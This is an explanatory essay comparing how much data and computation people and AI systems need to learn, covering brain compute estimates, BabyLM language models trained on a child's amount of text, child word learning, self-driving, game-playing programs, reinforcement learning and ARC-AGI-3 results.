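The better argument for a high figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Inputs on the same branch can interact, but simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry every input to the cell body. Carlsmith illustrates how much computation this could add with a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then performs one operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add up 100 of the inputs and perform such an operation before the cell body combines the results, the total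 is 1,120. Since dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these operations than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of 11 at most.

That cap assumes that every input uses a FLOP at every time step, even when no spike arrives, whereas Carlsmith's own count includes FLOPs only for spikes. If the extra operations have to run every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

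David Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity more directly (preprint 2019, journal publication 2021). They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Accurate prediction required a seven-layer network. Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor, NMDA, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from that receptor.

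Carlsmith thinks this suggests neurons may be more complex than the simple models assume, but he doesn't consider it strong evidence that the brain needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The researchers themselves think a smaller network could probably do the same job, and the brain may not depend on such exact timing. The compute needed to predict something also doesn't measure how much useful computation it performs. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though nobody could use the hurricane as one. The researchers propose teaching a real neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If that worked, it would be much stronger evidence for the high figure.

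### From a second to a childhood

Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a total between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leaving out sleep would lower these figures by about a third, which is small compared with the range's four orders of magnitude.

Forecasters usually round the central figure to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or just under 32 years. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used it as the "lifetime anchor" in her forecasts of when companies could train AI as capable as people. The anchor is the assumption that training such a system would take about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation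 that studies the transition to advanced AI, also gives 10²⁴ FLOP for "human lifetime learning" and bases a forecast on it. The agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because Cotra based her estimate on Carlsmith's and Forethought gives neither a derivation nor separate evidence.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5 × 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), an open model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. There seems to be no published estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. The table shows each model's training compute divided by the computation a brain performs by age 18.

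| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3,500 | 6,700 | 88,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 350 | 670 | 8,800 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 35 | 67 | 880 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.5 | 6.7 | 88 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.67 | 8.8 |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, all three models used more computation than a person does in growing up. At the top of his range, GPT-4 used about a third as much as a person. If every neuron required a seven-layer network, Grok 4's training would have used less than a two-thousandth of the computation of a childhood. It is therefore uncertain whether people or models use more. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, so people probably use less computation than the largest models, but it is very hard to say how much less.

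Like the ratios for text, these ratios compare how much computation each learner used, not how much it needed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly half the central estimate for a brain's first 18 years, yet it couldn't do most of what an 18-year-old can. Later models do more with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's best guess is that compute efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, about a year and a half after GPT-4's release, developers could have matched it with as much computation as a brain performs in those 18 years.

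### Computation per word

The gaps in data and computation are linked, because a learner's total computation is the number of words or tokens it receives times the average computation for each. Dividing the model's totals by the person's gives

data gap = compute gap × (brain's computation per word ÷ model's computation per token)

where each gap is the model's amount divided by the person's. Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a person with 200 million words and 10²⁴ FLOP. The data gap is 78,000 and the compute gap is 38. The brain performs 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. The model performs 6 × 405 billion, or about 2.4 × 10¹², per token, so the brain performs about 2,000 times as much:

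78,000 ≈ 38 × 2,000

A different estimate of the brain's speed changes both factors but not their product, which is the data gap. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the compute gap is 3,800 and the brain performs 20 times as much computation per word as the model does per token. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the figures are 0.38 and 200,000. The data gap doesn't depend on the brain's speed, so it is far more certain than the compute gap. It is also larger throughout Carlsmith's range, because even at the lowest speed the brain performs more computation per word than the model does per token.

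The brain's computation per word is so high partly because words are infrequent. Two hundred million words in a billion seconds is an average of one word every five seconds, so the calculation attributes five seconds of brain activity to each word. Most of that activity serves functions other than language, such as vision and balance, and about a third of it happens during sleep.

A rough correction counts only the brain's computation on language. Byrnes supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the sort of linguistic and conceptual work that a language model does. If a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s goes to such work, the brain uses 3 × 10¹³ FLOP on each word, which takes 0.3 seconds at 200 words a minute. That is about 12 times what Llama 3.1 405B uses on a token in training, instead of 2,000 times. The compute gap rises from 38 to about 6,000 because the person's total is now smaller.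 That total is probably too low, because people also think about what they have heard after the speaker has stopped.

The ratio of 38 therefore compares all of the brain's computation with that of a model trained on text, while the ratio of 78,000 counts only the words a person receives. If all of the brain's computation counts, what the child saw and touched should count as data too, which can shrink the data gap to almost nothing. If only words count as data, the compute gap is probably in the thousands, using Carlsmith's central figure.

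## Language models trained on a child's amount of language

Researchers have trained models on roughly a child's amount of language to find out how much text a model needs. These models come close to adults on tests of basic grammar, but do little better than guessing on tests of world knowledge.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Most of the evidence comes from BabyLM, a competition that academic researchers have run every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words (roughly what a child encounters by age 13) in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants may use their own. About 29% of the 2025 collection is conversation with children, and the rest is mainly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings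 of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as:

- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, take about 90% as the human level, based on 20 paid adults who judged 335 pairs each. The adults' combined judgement was right 96% of the time. The table shows scores that Bazin and colleagues collected for models trained on the two amounts of text.

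| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design from 2019 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa (2020) | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, winner in 2025 | 71% | |
| Simple Diffusion, winner in 2025 | | 77% |

(For GPT-BERT at 10 million words, the review gives 81% in its text and 71% in its table.)

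GPT-2 learns only to predict the next token. The winners build on BERT, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. ELC-BERT lets each layer draw on all the layers before it, and GPT-BERT trains one network both to fill in hidden tokens and to predict the next one. AMLM-Hard-Decay concentrates on hiding the tokens that the model predicts worst. Simple Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with a varying share of its tokens missing. ELC-BERT did as well with 10 million words as the older MiniBERTa did with 100 million, so a better method can reach the same performance with a tenth of the data.

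Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children handle grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-BERT, trained on twice that many words, came within about four percentage points of adults. On this test, the gap in sample efficiency is therefore far smaller than the 10⁵ ratio between the amounts of text that models and people receive.

Two features of the contest make the models look more efficient than they are, though. The first two rounds did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text, and the organisers found in 2024 that more passes improved performance. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, which is still a billion words in the Strict track. This limit is probably at least part of the reason scores were lower in 2025. The contest also let GPT-BERT take a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like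 passages written by a much larger language model, so some of GPT-BERT's efficiency may come from the larger model's training.

On BLiMP, some of the 2025 entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. This is good evidence that learning basic grammar doesn't require much data. It also shows that BLiMP doesn't measure most of what a model learns from the extra text, since the Llama model can do much that the small models can't. On GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the small models scored below both Llama and people.

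In the 2025 round, entrants submitted 32 models. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline and averaged scores across all the language tests. In the Strict track, the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0 and no entry beat it. Simple Diffusion scored 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, AMLM-Hard-Decay beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. Only four teams entered the Strict track, so the lack of progress there is weak evidence of what is possible with 100 million words.

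*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in that year's round. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models trained under the round's rules that learn how to split words into tokens instead of following a fixed scheme. Trained on 100 million words, they scored 78% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for GPT-2.

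### Ideas that failed

The most popular idea in the 2025 contest was curriculum learning, giving the model easy text before hard text, much as a child hears simple sentences first. Entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and complexity of sentence structure, but none of these orders has consistently improved scores. Bazin and colleagues report that it does help to choose each batch of text by its effect on the model's predictions at that stage of training. This method may have no counterpart in how children learn.

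Training on speech to children hasn't reliably helped either. GPT-2 models scored 61% on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. On a harder grammar test, models trained on 10 million words of a mixture consisting mostly of speech scored 65%, compared with 49% for models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If children benefit from the way adults talk to them, current models don't seem to benefit in the same way.

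Training on images as well as text has produced disappointing results so far. In 2024 no entry that did so beat the organisers' baselines, and the only such entry in 2025 scored 27 on the visual tests, against about 50 for the baselines. The organisers accept that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back, so these results are weak evidence against learning from images.

Feedback from a teacher model looks more promising, at least for storytelling. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write more than 300,000 short stories, which a larger Llama model rated for readability, coherence and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made the small model more likely to produce highly rated stories. After this training, a model that had first read 90 million words told better stories than one that had read 500 million words without feedback. One million words of input in the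 feedback stage improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

That ratio exaggerates the gain. The collection held 90 million words, so the other 410 million were rereadings of the same text. The million words exclude the model's own writing, which could have been up to 33 million tokens. The teacher whose ratings guided the training also judged the result. Most other test scores hardly changed, though the model got slightly better at tracking where objects are in a story.

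### Grammar that children rarely hear

BLiMP mostly covers grammar that appears in any large sample of English. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky are more interested in rules that children learn despite rarely hearing sentences that reveal them. They argue that the sentences children hear would fit many wrong rules, so children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be.

An English speaker, for example, turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only simpler sentences might move the first one and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report a test of two models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children. One followed the rule based on sentence structure in 26% of cases and the other in 15%. GPT-2 scored 65% on a wider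 set of such constructions after training on 10 million words and 69% after training on 50 million. With either amount, it did barely better than guessing at forming questions.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against treating the limits of current models as limits on what any model could do. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers changed the training task, and models then learned the structural rule from the same examples that had led earlier models to the wrong one. Bazin and colleagues note that the models in that study did not train on speech to children. It therefore remains open whether a model without inborn constraints could learn the rule from what children hear.

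The small models do learn some subtle patterns. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain) tested models from the 2024 contest on constructions, which are fixed pairings of form and meaning. The models had learned a wide range of them, including some that look the same on the surface.

### Recordings of individual children

A few researchers have trained models on what one child saw or heard, rather than on a mixture like BabyLM's that no child has ever heard. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to match about 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people said at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings, it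 chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 67%.

Sixty-one hours is about 1% of the child's waking life over those months, so the names of common objects seem to be learnable from very little exposure. But the test covered 22 categories, and the model's accuracy fell to 35% on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds. It had learned what a ball looked like in one child's home and was worse at recognizing other balls.

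BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera recordings, contains about 1,500 hours from many families. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used only its transcripts to train a separate model on each of 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. They also trained models on mixtures of families and on all 20 together, using GPT-2 and GPT-BERT in two sizes each. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million.

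The grammar test was Zorro, which resembles BLiMP but uses only words that small children commonly hear. Guessing gives 50%. Models trained on one family's transcript averaged between 55% and 58%, and models trained on the transcripts of all 20 families averaged between 63% and 67%. Scores on world knowledge stayed at 50% even with all the data. These are poor results, but an average family's transcript contains only as many words as a child hears in about 12 days, and all 20 together contain less than eight months' worth.

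Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families had scores that differed by several points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues measured 175 properties of each dataset. Models tended to do better when words predicted the words next to them well and when the grammatical patterns were more varied. They also did better when the child and the adults talked more, and when adults replied to the child more often.

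Feng and colleagues conclude that the quality of the talk matters as well as the amount. This is plausible, but their analysis can't show which qualities matter. They tested 175 properties on only 25 datasets, five of which combine data from the other 20. Several of the best predictors also measure how much text there was. The models' predictions did no better than simple word counts at explaining which words children learn first.

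### Accelerating returns

All these tests measure what a model has learned after a fixed amount of language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asks instead whether each further word of input teaches more than the one before. He used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. They covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and each child had at least three checklists. His model of their progress is

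log-odds that a child says a word = child's baseline + κ × log(age) − difficulty of the word

The odds are the probability that the child says the word divided by the probability that they don't. Children hear words at a roughly constant rate over these ages, so age is also a proxy for the amount of language heard. If κ (kappa) is 1, every hour of listening adds the same amount of evidence about a word. If κ is higher, later hours add more.

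Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups of children. Suppose a 20-month-old has a 20% chance of saying a certain word, and two months later has heard 10% more language. With κ at 1, the chance would rise to 22%, but with κ at 12 it rises to 44%. A model with κ fixed at 1 fits the checklists badly because it predicts that children won't learn some words until they are 21 years old, even though toddlers know them.

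Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the models predicted each of 609 words as the amount of text grew, and calculated a slope on the same scale as κ. The median slope was 1.16. When he applied the same calculation to the children's data, the medians for the five groups were between 6 and 10, and correcting for averaging over many children brought them back above 10. The difference between children and models therefore doesn't come from measuring them in different ways.

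The models' overall error also fell steadily. Each doubling of the training text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether the model had trained on half a million words or 24 million.

If these slopes held, the gap between children and models would widen with age. For each tenfold increase in the odds on a word, a child with κ at 12 needs 21% more experience, while a model with κ at 1.16 needs 7.3 times as much. If the two started level, the model would need 6 times as much language as the child after one such increase and 36 times as much after two. A model could then look nearly as efficient as a toddler and still fall far behind an older child.

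But the data stop at 36 months, and Frank doesn't show how long the acceleration lasts. His method also can't separate the effects of experience from those of growing up, because children gain experience as they grow. A two-year-old has a better memory than a one-year-old and processes speech faster, which would raise κ even if knowing earlier words didn't help children learn later ones.

### What the scores measure

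Small models trained on text other than the Baby Scale transcripts are also weak in world knowledge. EWoK, the test that Feng and colleagues used, checks whether a model rates a plausible continuation of a situation above an implausible one. The models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, trained on 100 million words, scored between 52% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A 13-year-old who has encountered as many words knows far more about everyday situations, but has also spent 13 years seeing and handling things. The tests can't show whether the models learn badly from text or whether the text leaves out what children learn through their senses.

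These models are also of little use for comparing human and machine reasoning. The BabyLM organisers hoped to test models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite research in which the mechanism for doing so appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For many of the comprehension tasks, the organisers must therefore train each model further on up to 10,000 examples, whereas a teenager wouldn't need this extra training.

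Even for grammar and vocabulary, the scores for models and children don't measure the same thing. BLiMP tests only which of two sentences a model rates as more probable. As Bazin and colleagues point out, people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, and they can produce their own sentences, which models that only fill in gaps aren't built to do. The parents' checklists count only words that a child says aloud. Many toddlers understand a word before they can pronounce it, so the checklists undercount the words they know. Some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at talking. Frank says the next step is to measure vocabulary directly, for instance by asking a child to point to the right picture, which is also how Vong and colleagues tested their model.

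## Learning a new skill after the basics are in place

BabyLM models start with random parameters, whereas an adult taking a new job and a language model that a company wants to use for the same job both start with prior knowledge. For work, the relevant comparison is how much practice each needs to learn one more skill. This comparison is also fairer than one with BabyLM models because both learners can use what they already know, although they don't know the same things.

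### Learning to drive

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. By 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 200 million miles on public roads, 330,000 times as far as the teenager. By then, Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles while supervising the company's self-driving software, 17 million times as far as the teenager.

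But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The essay claims that even if all of those years count as training data, the companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. This is about right for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and driving Tesla's 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour would take about 3,600 times as long. Driving Waymo's 200 million miles would take only about 70 times as long, but Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would raise the ratio to several hundred or more.

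Mileage is a poor measure of how much training a self-driving car needs. The cars drove many of those miles after they could already drive, and the companies don't have to train on all of them. A driverless car also has to deal with rare situations that a teenager with 20 hours of practice, who is still a beginner, might handle badly.

Tesla's driving network may need so much data partly because it is small, since larger networks can reach a given level of performance with less data. The network has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. Nobody knows how much the difference in size matters, because a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter.

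If people can learn to drive in 20 hours because they already have 16 years of general experience, a program that spent the equivalent of a childhood watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds should be able to do the same. No existing program can learn to drive this way. The network might be too large for a car or too expensive to train, but it seems more likely that developers are also missing something about how to learn from general experience. The same seems true in robotics. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks on their own.

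### Video games

Practice is easier to measure in video games. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Twelve networks then trained for 44 days by playing against one another. DeepMind's figures for training speed imply about 13,300 years of play in total, or 1,100 years per network, and a higher estimate is 60,000 years in total. A person who has practised for 10,000 hours has played for a little over one year. But people already know what soldiers and walls are before their first game, while AlphaStar had to learn this from play.

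Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps people. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They changed how the game looked without changing its layout or rules. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them only to finish as quickly as possible.

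| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with patterns that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Filled space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
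| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these object cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because the people who quit would probably have taken longer.

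The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key inputs to finish it, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures hid what the objects were. The program, which earned extra reward for exploring, needed about 4 million both times. Hiding the objects' identities cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to 600. If people had slowed down as much as they did in the hardest version of the full game, they would still have been about 120 times as efficient as the program. Even then, players knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from such knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

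Knowledge can also mislead people. In another simple game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

Newer programs need far less practice. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their program about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference score counts as 1, the program's average was 2.43 and its median 1.29. A few games inflate the average, especially Breakout, where it scored nearly 14 times the human level. It scored below the human reference in 11 games, and in nine of those no other program in the comparison beat the human score either.

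The program did best in fast games that award points often. In Private Eye, where points are rare, it scored 100, compared with a human score of 69,571. In Freeway it scored zero. These results fit Dubey and colleagues' finding that someone who can guess what a key is for doesn't have to wait for points to find out.

EfficientZero V2 started with random parameters for each game, so the two hours were all the experience it had. That was enough for it to win some of the games, partly because it rehearsed moves in a learned model of each game. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says that an earlier version played dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. Whether it learns from less data than a person therefore depends on whether simulated practice counts as data.

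### Hundreds of attempts at one task

A language model has read trillions of tokens before reinforcement learning begins, so a lack of prior knowledge can't easily explain why it needs so much practice. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But for each skill developers want a model to have, hundreds of experts write examples, scoring rules and explanations of their reasoning. For example, companies advertise for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files.

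Some of this spending may exceed what a model needs, since a company with many users may find it worth paying the two-hundredth expert for a small improvement. But the training method also requires a lot of practice. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The essay estimates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

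One reason is that the group must include both successes and failures. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

The other reason is that the score applies to the whole attempt. A correct solution may be 10,000 tokens long and contain two good ideas, several detours and a mistake that didn't matter. A single passing score doesn't show which parts helped. Over many attempts, the useful steps appear more often in the successes than in the failures, so training can gradually favour them.

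The information in a pass-or-fail result can be calculated. If the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A result that was almost certain in advance therefore carries very little information. The table shows how much information a model receives by the time it can expect its first success.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Expected attempts until first success | Bits received by then |
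|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 | 11 |

At a 1% success rate and 10,000 tokens an attempt, the model writes a million tokens to receive about 8 bits of information. Ordinary text carries roughly 4 bits a token, so two tokens of text contain as much. An expert's written solution of 10,000 tokens would contain about 40,000 bits.

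Most of those 40,000 bits encode details the model doesn't need to learn, such as the expert's choice of words. Patel thinks the small amount of information in a reward may even be an advantage, because training then changes only what affects the result and is less likely to overwrite other skills. Developers can also use more detailed scores, such as a grade with eight equally likely levels, which carries 3 bits. But a student told which line of a proof is wrong learns much more from one failure than a pass-or-fail reward can convey.

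Needing so many attempts also limits what a model can practise. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task, each with its own copy of the code. But Amazon would block a thousand programs that kept testing its checkout page, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case with one decision changed. Patel suggests this limit is one reason models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code. Developers can build copies of popular websites for practice, though he says this takes a lot of work.

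### Learning from the prompt

Language models learn much faster from what is in the prompt than from training. A good model can often use a company's own programming interface correctly after reading the manual once, even if the interface was not in its training data. It can also pick up an invented notation from one or two examples, or follow the conventions of a program it has just been shown.

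As a model reads, it computes and stores a set of numbers for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. It can learn from a manual this way because pretraining has already taught it what functions, dates and error messages are, so the manual only has to supply the details. An adult reading the rules of a new card game is in much the same position. Learning from a manual in this way is the strongest evidence against the view that language models are always slow learners.

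As with GPT-3, though, the model may partly be recognising something from its training, since a new interface usually resembles hundreds of older ones. A better test would use tasks unfamiliar to both people and models, and measure how much experience each needs to learn them.

### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed such a test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped the test would provide the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The test is a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and anything close to an existing game. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, and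 none should take much more than 20.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, set by the median person among those who finished the level. For each level,

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The designers limit the credit for beating people so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

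When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. The table shows how quickly this changed. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember between moves.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
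| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

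ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. By this measure, Astra needs less experience than a typical person to learn a small, unfamiliar game.

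The claim that people can solve all the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, which was the designers' condition for keeping it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human score look low, but one would expect an average well below 100% given how the designers chose the games.

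Counting actions also leaves out the reasoning a model does before each move, which can run to thousands of tokens. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra may therefore need less experience than a person but much more computation, though prices are only a rough guide to computation.

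The games also may not have been equally new to people and models. ARC Prize believes that some developers' models had trained, accidentally or deliberately, on puzzles much like those in its two earlier tests. In one case, a Gemini model used the test's numbering of colours even though the prompt didn't include it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the 25 public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. People who have played video games for years also start with some practice.

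Memory greatly affected scores. OpenAI found that the harness used in the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning to "none", far above its best score with the standard harness.

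Scores achieved with a harness don't always reflect the model's own ability. Strands Agents says Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its harness, but this is the vendor's own claim. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness, built with knowledge of some public games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In such cases, the people who wrote the harness did some of the learning.

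### Learning on the job

When a game ends, the model loses whatever it learned unless someone saves the record. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person can't make new long-term memories. Patel considers this memory loss a major obstacle to replacing employees with AI. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, because they have to learn how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. A model might learn the same things during a long session, but the next session starts without them.

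Some researchers reply that a model could keep all six months in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Patel presents this argument but doubts that the approach scales. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. In training, it had about 0.075 bits of parameter storage for each token it read, 35 million times less. That ratio compares storage rather than learning, since a token of text contains far less than 320 kilobytes of information, but the model still needs that much memory for each token it keeps in context.

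Six months of work is about 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, the text alone would come to 2.7 million tokens and take up about 850 gigabytes of memory, which a large server could hold. Patel puts video at about a million tokens an hour, so 1,000 hours would take up 320,000 gigabytes. The case for long contexts is therefore much stronger for jobs that consist mostly of text. Newer designs also need less memory per token, and a model can summarise old material, as OpenAI's did in the puzzle games.

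A model may also perform worse with a long context. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then use it with long ones. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. That is possible, but Amodei's remark also suggests training on longer contexts as a remedy.

Another solution is for the model to write notes for later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this can give a model the facts it needs, but that it becomes more capable only when developers train the next generation. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and leave notes for the next student, who has never played either. The comparison fits skills that take practice. But much of what a new employee learns is facts, such as who approves expenses or why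 the sales database has two entries for each customer, and notes can pass those on.

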